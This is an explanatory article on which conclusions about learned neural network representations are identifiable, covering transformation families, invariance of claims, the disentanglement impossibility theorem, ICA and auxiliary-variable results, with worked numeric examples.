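# Identifiability limits on conclusions drawn from learned representations

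## What it means to know a representation only up to a transformation

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Researchers study representations to find out how a network arrives at its outputs, and sometimes to learn about the things the data describe. They might report that two inputs have nearby representations, or that one coordinate varies with the brightness of an image. Whether such a report means anything depends on how far the data and training determine the representation. A quantity is identifiable if they determine it uniquely, or uniquely up to a stated set of transformations. Neural network representations are rarely identifiable in the strict sense, but many are identifiable up to a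 set of transformations.

### A small example

Suppose the last hidden layer of a network has two coordinates, and the network computes h = (3, 4) for an input A. It then multiplies the coordinates by the weights (1, 2) and adds the results to get 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. We can rescale the weights that produce the coordinates so that, for every input, the first coordinate doubles and the second halves. If we make the opposite change to the weights that come after, (1, 2) becomes (0.5, 4). The representation of A is now (6, 2), and its length has gone from 5 to about 6.3, but the output is still 6 × 0.5 + 2 × 4 = 11.

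The stretch also changes relations between inputs. Let a second input B have the representation (4, −3), which is at a right angle to (3, 4) and gives the output −2. The stretch moves B to (8, −1.5). Its output is still −2, but the angle between A and B shrinks from 90 degrees to about 29. A researcher who took the right angle as a sign that the network treats A and B as unrelated would reach a different conclusion about the stretched network, even though both networks give the same output for every input.

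The stretch is an allowed transformation, meaning a change to the representation that, with matching changes elsewhere in the model, leaves everything observed unchanged. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, give the general form for a network of two linear layers. If W₁ produces the representation and W₂ turns it into the output, then for any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The product W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ equals W₂W₁, so the output stays the same for every input.

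Which transformations are allowed depends on what "everything observed" includes. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives a strict definition, in which a change g of the parameters θ must satisfy f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every possible input x. Looser definitions require only that the loss (the error that training minimises) stays the same, or that the outputs agree on a limited set of data. More transformations satisfy the looser definitions, so an observer with less data can rule out fewer of them.

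Statisticians first defined identifiability for parameters. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, state the classical condition: if two settings of the parameters give the same probability distribution, they must be the same setting. Neural networks almost never meet this condition, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the parameters but not the function. Roeder and his co-authors therefore study the function that computes the representation, and prove that for a large class of prediction models, training determines it up to an invertible linear map.

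### Families of transformations

The table shows the representation (3, 4) after one transformation from each allowed family. The output remains 11 in every row.

| Family | What it may do | (3, 4) becomes | Weights (1, 2) become | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed permutation | Reorder coordinates and flip their signs | (−4, 3) | (−2, 1) | Coordinate values, apart from order and sign; lengths and angles |
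| Per-coordinate scaling | Multiply each coordinate by its own nonzero factor | (6, 2) | (0.5, 4) | The axes, and which coordinates are zero |
| Rotation (reflections included) | Turn or mirror the whole space | (5, 0) | (2.2, 0.4) | Lengths, distances and angles |
| Invertible linear map | Stretch and shear as well | (7, 4) | (1, 1) | Straight lines, and what a linear readout can recover |
| Arbitrary invertible map | Bend the space in any way that can be undone | (27, 4) | The next step must first take a cube root | Whether two inputs share a vector |

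The families run from narrow to wide, though they do not nest perfectly. Every signed permutation is also a rotation in the sense used here. Scalings and rotations overlap only in sign flips, and all of them are invertible linear maps. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, add shifts by a constant vector, which a network can absorb in the constant term of its next layer.

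Which family applies depends partly on the architecture. Reordering neurons works with any activation function, the nonlinear function that a layer applies to each coordinate. Continuous rescaling requires a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so doubling its input doubles its output. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling fails for general activations such as sigmoid and tanh. A tanh layer permits sign flips instead, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

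The training objective can narrow the family further. In the example, the squared lengths of the representation and the weights add up to 25 + 5 = 30. The stretch raises this sum to 56.25, while the rotation in the table leaves it at 30. Penalising the sum during training therefore favours some stretches over others but does not distinguish between rotations.

Braun and colleagues studied two-layer linear networks trained on a task that links items to positions in a hierarchy. Among the solutions with minimal error, they could choose one whose hidden representations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant, which has nothing to do with the hierarchy. When they allowed only solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights, the representations could differ only by a rotation, so the data determined the similarities between items. Inferring the hierarchy from the hidden layer is therefore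 reasonable if the network is known to be at or near one of these smallest-weight solutions, but low error alone does not establish that.

The table does not cover changes to the number of coordinates, which can also preserve the output. For example, appending a third coordinate with the value 100 to (3, 4) and giving it the weight 0 leaves the output at 11 but increases the length from 5 to about 100. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that a broad class of function-preserving changes in networks with one hidden layer consists of adding, duplicating and scaling features. For ReLU-like activations, they correlated the pattern of similarities among inputs with a fixed reference pattern. As the number of neurons grows, networks with the same function can reach a wider range of correlations,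 up to limits that do not depend on the function. For some sets of test inputs, those limits are arbitrarily close to 1 and −1. Choosing the smallest weights again removes the ambiguity, under conditions stated in the paper.

Researchers disagree about which family of transformations is right, even for ordinary networks. Klabunde and colleagues recount that Raghu and co-authors favoured invertible linear maps because a following linear layer can undo any of them. Kornblith and co-authors replied that training is not invariant to such maps, and that with more neurons than input examples, every full-rank representation would count as equivalent to every other. They preferred rotations. Part of this dispute is whether to count only the outputs as observed, or also how training reaches them.

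### The governing rule

A conclusion is supported only if it is the same for every representation that remains possible. The philosopher Patrick Suppes applied this rule to measurement in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, where he called a statement about numerical quantities empirically meaningful only if its truth value is invariant under the appropriate transformations. Temperature was one of his examples, since the zero point and unit of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are both arbitrary. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" may hold for 20 and 10 degrees Celsius, but it fails when the same temperatures are given as 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. "The temperature rose as much today as it did yesterday" has the same truth value on either scale. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) recounts that the psychologist S. S. Stevens recommended using only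 statistics that do not change between legitimate ways of assigning the numbers, such as inches and centimetres.

*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) extends the idea to models with hidden variables. It calls a task identifiable if two laboratories that fit different but equivalent models to the same data must reach the same conclusion, even though the model as a whole is not identifiable. What a model produces at a particular hidden value is usually not identifiable, because the value has no meaning outside its own model. In the example, the vector (3, 4) gives 11 with the weights (1, 2) and 17.5 with the weights (0.5, 4). Whether two hidden variables are statistically independent is identifiable, as long as equivalent models can differ only by transforming each variable separately.

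The choice of a family of transformations deserves as much scrutiny as the measurement. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves that rotating the learned category vectors together with the weights that multiply them leaves every prediction unchanged. He concludes that interpretation should rest on predictive performance and structural relationships, not on the values of single coordinates. He acknowledges that other invertible linear maps also preserve the predictions, but sets them aside mainly because his later analysis depends on lengths and inner products. That dependence does not make lengths identifiable. The penalty on squared norms in his training objective is a better reason to set these maps aside, because it excludes many of the stretches that would leave the predictions unchanged.

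According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Barbiero and co-authors apply a similar principle to explanations of networks. They attribute any difference between two explanations to the interpreter's choice of description when the underlying internal descriptions lead to the same behaviour. The paper objects that this leaves unclear how violating the principle would make an existing method fail in a concrete case. The objection is fair for the principle in its general form, but a computed example can answer it. A method that scores inputs by the angle between them would score A and B as unrelated in one network and closely related in its twin.

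### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a network is trained on pictures of a white square, and its representation moves along one direction as the square moves to the right. A researcher may want to draw any of three conclusions from this.

- **About this network:** its output depends on that direction.
- **About retraining:** any network trained in the same way would contain a corresponding direction.
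- **About the world:** horizontal position is one of the factors that generated the pictures.

These claims need different evidence. Intervening on the direction and observing the output gives evidence about how this one network computes. A claim about retraining needs more training runs, or a theorem about what all runs have in common. A claim about the world needs assumptions about how the data were generated, because unlabelled data alone do not identify the underlying factors.

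The coordinates of a single network's activations may be arbitrary, even though the activations and weights are facts about that network. Anyone who has the weights can run the network on A and get (3, 4) every time, but the choice of coordinates may still be arbitrary, just as a town's position on a map is a fact although the mapmaker chose the grid. Dzhafarov explains in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis* that an unambiguous statement that fails the invariance test can be turned into an equivalent one that passes by spelling out the constants that depend on the choice of measurement. For example, "The first coordinate of A is 3" fails, but it passes when reworded as "In the coordinates of this weight file, the first coordinate of A is 3." The narrower wording makes it clear that the statement implies little about the computation.

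Setting the first coordinate of A to zero lowers the output from 11 to 8, and the same operation in the stretched network also gives 8. In the rotated network, where A is (5, 0), it gives 0. Scaling therefore preserves the effect of deleting the first coordinate, but rotation does not. The claim holds under rotation if it is stated in terms of a direction instead of a coordinate. The rotation carries the original first axis to (0.6, −0.8). Removing the part of (5, 0) that lies along this direction leaves (3.2, 2.4), and the rotated weights again give an output of 8. In the vocabulary of *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026), the output after deletion is invariant under the rotation, and the direction is equivariant, meaning that it changes in a known way.

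*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) points out that a rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron and still keep them in separate subspaces, so looking at neurons one at a time can miss real structure. The paper re-examines recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, trained on a set of cognitive tasks. Earlier work had found clusters of specialised neurons in networks with rectifying activations such as ReLU, but none in networks with certain other activations. A search over subspaces found strong double dissociations in those other networks too, meaning that one subspace mattered for one task and a different subspace for another. The absence of neuron clusters therefore did not show that these networks mixed their tasks.

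### Statistical and structural identifiability

Claims about retraining and claims about the world each have their own form of identifiability. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, define both with room for error. Let S be the set of all parameter settings that minimise the expected loss, let f_θ be the function that computes the representation under the setting θ, and let H be a family of transformations. The representation is statistically ε-nearly identifiable up to H if, for every two settings θ and θ′ in S, some h in H satisfies

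‖f_θ − h∘f_θ′‖ ≤ ε.

Any two perfect training runs agree to within ε after a transformation from H. The double bars denote the largest distance over all inputs, ignoring a set of probability zero. If ε = 0, the agreement is exact.

Structural identifiability replaces the other training run by the world. Let u(x) be the vector of unobserved factors that best accounts for the input x. The model ε-nearly identifies u up to H if, for every θ in S, some h in H satisfies

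‖h∘f_θ − u‖ ≤ ε.

If H contains only rotations, this implies statistical identifiability, because two runs that each lie within ε of u after a rotation lie within 2ε of each other after a rotation. Families of transformations that stretch without limit could magnify the error, so Nelson and colleagues require a bound on the stretching.

The converse is false. One of Nelson and colleagues' examples is a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. Suppose y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line has slope 1 and intercept −1/6, and anyone with enough data will find it. The slope is statistically identifiable, yet the process that produced the data has no such parameter. Agreement among retrained networks can likewise reflect a shared approximation. Nelson and colleagues trace the two notions to separate traditions, one in mathematical statistics and one in econometrics.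 In the econometric tradition, Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure could have produced the distribution of observed variables.

The error term limits how fine a conclusion can be. If two runs agree up to a rotation and an error of ε, the distance between two inputs can differ between the runs by up to 2ε, and the difference between two such distances by up to 4ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and, in one run, input A is 3.0 from B and 3.3 from C. The gap of 0.3 is smaller than 0.4, so in another run C could be closer to A than B is.

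Aligning trained networks still leaves a noticeable error. Nelson and colleagues aligned two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and measured the average remaining distance as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space. It was 0.219 after the best permutation, 0.150 after the best rigid alignment (a rotation with a shift and an overall rescaling) and 0.131 after the best linear map. For two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, the figures were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. Some of the fall is automatic, because a wider family of transformations has more freedom to fit. The figures are also averages, whereas ε in the definition bounds the worst case. The definition also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which no real training run attains.

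### The order of work

The first step in judging a conclusion is to state it precisely enough that it could be shown false, and to say whether it is about this network, any retrained version of it, or the world. For example, "the network represents A and B as unrelated" can be restated as "the vectors for A and B are perpendicular in this network".

The next step is to work out which transformations remain possible, given the architecture, the training objective and the observations. With a linear readout and no penalty on the weights, the outputs are consistent with any invertible linear transformation of the representation. A norm penalty may narrow these to rotations.

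It makes sense to choose a measurement only after establishing which transformations remain possible, and its value must stay the same under all of them. The angle between A and B qualifies if only rotations remain. Stretches can change that angle, so if they remain too, the researcher must change the measurement or give up the claim.

The last step is to test the claim numerically. For a claim about one network, the researcher draws random transformations from the family, changes the weights to match, confirms that the outputs stay the same and recomputes the measurement. For a claim about retraining, the researcher retrains the model from other random starting points and checks whether the result exceeds the error between runs. A claim about the world needs a comparison with factors known independently of the network, such as the recorded positions of the white square.

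## What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal about the factors behind it

Suppose a researcher has many pictures of a white square. The square's horizontal position and brightness vary from picture to picture, but nobody has recorded either. A network trained on the pictures alone represents each one with two coordinates, and the researcher wants to say that one coordinate is position and the other is brightness.

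Researchers call a representation disentangled if each coordinate follows one factor of variation, and entangled if a change in one factor moves several coordinates. Calling a representation disentangled is therefore a claim about the world, and disentanglement is a special case of structural identifiability. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can establish disentanglement for arbitrary data without labels or further assumptions.

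### The impossibility theorem

Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be a list of at least two hidden factors that are statistically independent, so that their joint density is the product of the separate densities. Locatello and his co-authors prove that there are infinitely many invertible functions f, each mapping the range of z onto itself, with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same probability distribution as z.
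- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point.

Because of the second property, a small change in any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z). The code f(z) is therefore completely entangled with the real factors, yet has the same distribution.

The proof builds f explicitly. In the example, let position and brightness be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The construction takes three steps:

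1. **From uniform to Gaussian.** Replace each number u by the value below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability u. This turns (0.84, 0.50) into about (1, 0).
2. **Rotate.** A 45-degree turn takes (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). Two independent standard Gaussian variables form a round cloud, so the turn does not change their distribution.
3. **From Gaussian back to uniform.** Undo the first step on each coordinate separately. This gives about (0.76, 0.76).

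The table follows four pictures through these steps.

| Position, brightness | As Gaussian values | After the turn | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.84, 0.50) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.76, 0.76) |
| (0.50, 0.84) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| (0.98, 0.98) | (2.05, 2.05) | (0, 2.90) | (0.50, 1.00) |

The pictures in the first and second rows differ only in position, and those in the first and third rows differ only in brightness, but both coordinates of the mixed code change in each case.

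The conversion to Gaussian values is necessary because rotating the square of possible uniform values directly by 45 degrees would produce a diamond, which anyone who plotted the codes would notice. For factors with other distributions, the construction first uses each factor's cumulative distribution to make it uniform, then converts back at the end. In two dimensions, any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees works, so there are infinitely many mixed codes. In higher dimensions, Locatello and his co-authors use a family of reflections whose matrices have no zero entries.

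### Why both codes give the same data

Let D be the process that turns a position and a brightness into a picture. A second process, D′, takes a mixed code, applies f⁻¹ to recover the position and brightness, and then applies D. D′ therefore makes the same picture from (0.76, 0.76) as D makes from (0.84, 0.50).

Two worlds could each generate pictures from pairs of independent uniform numbers, one using D and the other D′. Since f⁻¹ turns independent uniform pairs into independent uniform pairs, the same pictures appear with the same frequencies in both worlds. A representation that is disentangled in one world is entangled in the other, and a learner that sees only pictures cannot tell which world it is in. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, stress that the result holds even with infinite data.

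Position and brightness may well be the real factors, and the mixed pair artificial, but anyone who concludes this is relying on knowledge of squares and lamps that is not in the distribution of pictures.

### The earlier result in nonlinear ICA

Independent component analysis (ICA) finds coordinates for the data that are as statistically independent as possible. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this criterion does not identify the factors when an unknown nonlinear function has mixed them, because infinitely many sets of independent coordinates fit the data. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) describes these sets as having "no trivial relation with each other".

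The Darmois construction shows how easy it is to make variables independent. Applied to the heights and weights of a population, it replaces each person's height with its percentile, and each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The two new numbers are independent by construction, but they need not be hidden causes of anything. Starting with weight instead of height gives a different independent pair. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the construction produces independent components even when the true sources were not independent. Independence among the coordinates of a learned code is therefore no evidence that they match the real factors.

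Locatello and his co-authors acknowledge this history. They describe the explicit construction of two completely entangled codes as the main novelty of their theorem.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so it does not rule out that a particular method finds the real factors in a particular data set. For instance, the rival process D′ contains an extra nonlinear step, so a training method that favours simple decoders might learn D. Locatello and colleagues call such preferences inductive biases. They argue that a method needs them in both the model and the data, meaning that the model must favour some solutions over others and the favoured solutions must be the true ones for that data.

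An entangled code also loses no information. Since f is invertible, anyone who knew f could recover position and brightness exactly from the mixed code. The theorem limits what a single coordinate means, not how useful the whole representation is for prediction.

The proof covers only independent factors, although Locatello and his co-authors expected a similar result for dependent ones. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves that no fixed distribution of the hidden variables is enough to make them identifiable, whether or not it makes them independent. The remaining ambiguity may be weaker than complete mixing of the variables.

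### The 12,000-model study

Whether the methods of the time had useful inductive biases was an empirical question, and the same 2019 paper reports a large experiment on it. All the methods were versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder, which turns a picture into a distribution over codes, and a decoder, which turns a code back into a picture. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes whose distribution departs from a chosen one, usually a standard Gaussian. The best-known variant, the β-VAE, maximises

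E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where the first term measures reconstruction, KL measures how far the encoder's distribution q lies from the chosen distribution p, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The other five methods change the penalty in various ways. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, for example, penalise statistical dependence between the coordinates of the code.

Locatello and his co-authors trained the six methods on seven data sets of small images, most of them synthetic, with known true factors. They used six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. They kept the network architecture the same throughout and scored each model with six published measures of disentanglement.

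On average, the training objective explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. The objective and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A run with a poor setting could therefore beat a run with a good one if it had a luckier seed. Locatello and his co-authors fixed the penalty strengths in advance, and they acknowledge that some methods might have done better with other values.

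The methods did not reliably achieve even the independence they aimed for. Codes sampled from the encoder became less correlated as the penalty grew. But researchers normally use the mean of the encoder's distribution as the representation, and the coordinates of the mean generally became more correlated. DIP-VAE-I was an exception because its penalty acts directly on the mean.

Large differences between runs would be tolerable if researchers could pick out the good ones, but all six scores require the true factors or labels for them. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to the scores. Locatello and his co-authors therefore tried to transfer settings by taking the one that scored best on one data set and one measure, training with a different seed, and comparing the result with a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of trials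 in which the transferred setting did at least as well as the random model.

| | Evaluated on the same data set | Evaluated on a different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Picking at random would succeed in about half of the trials. Reaching 80.7% requires labels for the same data set. A researcher without them has to borrow settings from another data set, which beats chance by between five and ten percentage points (right-hand column). Borrowing settings also doesn't help the researcher tell a good seed from a bad one, and the seed accounted for about two fifths of the variance.

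Training runs that share a bias can all learn the same mixed code, even with different seeds. This is a problem for a proposal mentioned in the 2020 commentary, which is to select models by their stability on the assumption that runs that agree have probably found something real.

In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues extended the study to more than 14,000 models, eight data sets and seven measures, and reached the same main conclusions. They also found that the measures differ systematically in what they count as disentangled. These percentages come from one family of small models from the late 2010s, so they are weak evidence of how often a current network would find the true factors. The theorem still applies, however, so later work has had to supply the missing assumptions or labels.

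### How linear ICA undoes a rotation

The oldest such assumption is that the mixing is linear. Linear ICA assumes that x = As, where s is a vector of independent factors and A is an unknown invertible matrix. This excludes the rival process D′ from the example, because D′ is nonlinear, and leaves only linear rivals.

A preliminary step called whitening rules out most of these by transforming the data so that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. This removes any stretch or shear but leaves an unknown rotation, which correlations cannot determine. With 10 factors, the matrix A has 100 entries, but the variances and covariances of the data provide only 55 numbers. The missing 45 are the numbers needed to specify a rotation in 10 dimensions.

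If the factors are Gaussian, nothing else in the data determines the rotation either. The density of n independent standard Gaussian factors is

p(s) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖s‖²/2),

which depends only on the length of s, and a rotation keeps lengths. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace this ambiguity to classical factor analysis, where statisticians call it factor rotation. They observe that most deep generative models inherit it, because these models also start from uncorrelated Gaussian variables.

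Non-Gaussian factors break the symmetry. Two independent uniform factors fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The diamond's coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because the vertical coordinate has to be close to zero near the right-hand tip, whereas it can take many values in the middle. The coordinates become independent again only if we rotate the diamond until its sides are parallel to the axes.

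ICA can find that position by looking for the least Gaussian coordinates. This works because, loosely speaking, the central limit theorem makes a sum of independent variables closer to Gaussian than its parts are. Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 0 for a Gaussian variable and −1.2 for a uniform one. For the mixture cos θ · s₁ + sin θ · s₂ of two uniform factors with variance 1, it equals −1.2 (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This is −1.2 when θ is 0, where the mixture is just s₁, and −0.6 at 45 degrees. For Gaussian factors it is 0 at every angle, so the search cannot distinguish one angle from another.

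Linear ICA recovers each factor up to order, sign and scale. The data can also partly test the assumption that they are a linear mixture of independent factors. If no linear map makes the coordinates independent, the assumption is false. Nonlinear ICA has no such test, because the Darmois construction always finds independent coordinates.

### Processes that nearly preserve distances

ICA can still help with a nonlinear mixture if some other assumption reduces the remaining ambiguity to a rotation. For example, *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) reports that Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that two factors are identifiable up to a rotation if the mixing is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles locally.

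More recent work assumes that the process behind the data nearly preserves distances, so that equal steps in the factors produce roughly equal changes in the data. Nelson and colleagues credit Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) with first combining this assumption with ICA, for the case where the process preserves distances exactly. If the network's decoder also preserves distances, then so does the map from the true factors to the learned code, which means it can only rotate, reflect and shift the factors. When the factors are also independent and non-Gaussian, ICA can undo the rotation.

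The table of four pictures shows why the mixed code is ruled out. The picture at (0.98, 0.98) in the original code lies 0.68 from the centre (0.50, 0.50). In the mixed code it lies at about (0.50, 1.00), only 0.50 from the centre. Other pictures move outwards, such as the one at (0.98, 0.50), whose distance from the centre grows from 0.48 to 0.60. Because mixing changes these distances, D′ does not preserve distances if D does.

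Nelson and colleagues relax the assumption. They require that the process g change small distances by no more than a factor of 1 + δ in either direction, and they place the same kind of bound on the decoder. If the autoencoder also reconstructs its inputs perfectly, its code matches the true factors up to a rotation, a shift and an error that depends on these bounds. Applying ICA then leaves only the order and signs of the factors undetermined, again up to an error. They also give a related result about the intermediate layers of retrained networks, which needs no assumption about the world.

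A moving white square nearly meets the condition. When it moves sideways by a small step, it gains a thin strip of white pixels on one side and loses an equal strip on the other, wherever it is. If the square's size also varies, larger squares have longer strips, so the process distorts distances. Nelson and colleagues calculate that the distortion factor is at most √(R/R₀) when the half-width ranges from R₀ to R, provided the square's edges are smoothed and its position and size are suitably scaled. For half-widths between 0.1 and 0.4, this bound is 2.

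The assumption is hard to check for real data. A researcher can measure how much a trained decoder stretches distances, but cannot inspect the true process that generated the data. Nelson and colleagues call the difficulty of testing these bounds the main limitation of their work, and they test the assumption's consequences instead.

### Plain autoencoders with ICA

In one of these tests, Nelson and colleagues trained plain autoencoders on four image data sets with recorded factors and then applied ICA to the codes. A plain autoencoder learns only to reconstruct its input, without the VAE's penalty on the distribution of codes. They varied only the weight decay, a penalty on large weights that also limits how far the decoder can stretch distances. The table gives the modularity score, which is 1 when every coordinate encodes a single factor. The standard errors are for the models they trained;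 the β-VAE and QLAE scores come from earlier work.

| Data set | Plain autoencoder | Autoencoder + ICA | β-VAE | QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D | 0.42 ± 0.05 | 0.44 ± 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D | 0.37 ± 0.14 | 0.68 ± 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.41 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

ICA roughly doubled the modularity of the plain autoencoder on Shapes3D and raised it substantially on Falcor3D and Isaac3D. It did not change a second score, which measures how much information about the factors the code contains. The autoencoder had therefore already captured the information, and ICA only found better axes for it. On MPI3D, which contains photographs of a real robot arm, ICA made almost no difference.

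The averages of 0.65 and 0.59 make the comparison with the β-VAE look more decisive than it is. The win is clear on Shapes3D, but the gaps on the other three data sets are small compared with the standard errors. QLAE, a model that restricts each coordinate to a small set of learned values, did at least as well as the autoencoder with ICA on all four data sets.

Model selection is again a problem. Nelson and colleagues followed an established protocol that uses labels to decide which setting to report, and they chose the weight decay with the best modularity. The baselines had the same advantage, so the comparison between methods is reasonable. But the scores are a best case, and someone without labels could not choose the weight decay this way.

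### Cell microscopy and the random-rotation baseline

Nelson and colleagues also tried the recipe on real data for which nobody knows all the factors. They used representations from OpenPhenom, a large autoencoder trained on microscope images of stained cells, and tested whether a classifier could detect from them that a particular gene had been perturbed. These images also vary for technical reasons, such as differences between experimental plates, so they tested the classifier on plates that were not in its training data.

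They compared four versions of the same representation: the original, one that was whitened, one that was whitened and then given the rotation ICA finds, and one that was whitened and then rotated at random. The middle column of the table gives the AUROC (the probability that the classifier ranks a perturbed sample above an unperturbed one) as a simple average over the six genes. The right-hand column shows how much better the most important quarter of the coordinates predicted the perturbation than the rest did.

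| Representation | Average AUROC | Concentration in the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.163 |
| Whitened | 0.72 | 0.332 |
| Whitened + ICA | 0.73 | 0.386 |
| Whitened + random rotation | 0.70 | 0.287 |

The random rotation changes only the axes of the whitened representation, so any difference between the last two rows is due to the choice of axes. ICA outperformed the random rotation for all six genes, by 0.023 to 0.043. Whitening accounts for much of the improvement over the original representation, and without the random rotation as a baseline, a reader could have credited all of it to ICA.

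The axes matter here partly because the classifier is an ensemble of decision trees, each of which splits the data on one coordinate at a time. An ordinary linear classifier could have compensated for any rotation by adjusting its weights. The result supports the claim that the ICA axes separate biological from technical variation better than arbitrary axes do. It is weaker evidence that single axes correspond to single biological factors, because there was no record of those factors to compare the axes with.

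### Observing something besides the data

Another way to restore identifiability is to observe an additional variable that is related to the factors. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* calls it an auxiliary variable u. It could be the time a picture was taken, the previous frame of a video, the sound recorded with a video, or a noisy class label. Current theory still starts from the limit that Hyvärinen and Pajunen found, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) presents auxiliary variables as the breakthrough that overcame it.

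Khemakhem and colleagues assume that the factors are independent once u is known, that their distributions change with u, and that different factor values never produce the same noise-free data. For each value of u, every factor must follow a distribution from the exponential families, a broad class that includes the Gaussian. The process that turns factors into data can otherwise be arbitrarily complicated.

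Knowing u can expose a mixed code. Suppose someone took the pictures on two days, and u records the day. On the Gaussian scale, position and brightness both have variance 1 on Monday. On Tuesday the square moves more, and the variance of position rises to 4. The 45-degree turn still gives independent coordinates on Monday, but on Tuesday its two coordinates each have variance 2.5 and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, which is a correlation of 0.6. Someone who knows which day each picture comes from can therefore reject the turned code. When u is known, a rival code has to keep its coordinates independent under several distributions at once, which is harder than under one.

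If the days differed only in the average position of the square, the rotated coordinates would be independent on both days, and the rotation could not be detected. Likewise, in the simplest case, the theorem guarantees recovery of fixed functions of the individual factors only up to an invertible linear map. When u changes more than just the averages, the linear map usually reduces to a reordering, so each recovered coordinate follows one factor, though perhaps on a distorted scale.

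Researchers can check part of the assumption by testing whether the data change with u and how well the model fits at each value of u. A model that fits poorly at some values is probably wrong, but a good fit does not prove that the real factors are independent given u. Khemakhem and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data with known factors. It recovered the factors closely, while a comparable model without u did not.

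### Class labels

Ordinary classification also supplies an auxiliary variable, the class. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that under certain conditions a network trained to predict class labels recovers the hidden factors up to an invertible linear map, even though the factors themselves are never labelled.

They assume that the factors form a vector z of length 1 and that each class c has a typical vector v_c. Examples of a class scatter around its typical vector with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. Different factor vectors must give different data, and there must be enough classes whose typical vectors point in enough different directions. Training must also reach the global minimum of the usual classification loss.

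The argument is short if all classes are equally common. Given z, the true probability of class c is then proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). The network computes a representation f(x) and gives class c a probability proportional to exp(β w_c·f(x)), where w_c is a learned weight vector and β a scale. At the minimum of the loss these probabilities agree. Comparing two classes c and c′ and taking logarithms gives

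β (w_c − w_c′)·f(x) = κ (v_c − v_c′)·z.

Each pair of classes yields one linear equation of this form. When the differences between typical vectors span the whole space, these equations force f(x) to be a linear function of z. But if, for example, all classes had the same typical brightness, none of the equations would involve brightness, and the loss would not reward the network for encoding it. The claim that almost any classification task is sufficient therefore depends heavily on the classes being varied enough.

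In simulations that met the assumptions, with 5 factors and 100 classes, a linear map from the representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors. This fell to 82.1% with 20 factors, and to 65.5% with 5 factors in very tight clusters, so meeting the assumptions did not guarantee good recovery in practice. When the clusters did not have the assumed shape, the map still explained 99.6% of the variance if they were Gaussian and 85.4% if they were Laplace-distributed, so a high score is not evidence that the assumed shape is correct.

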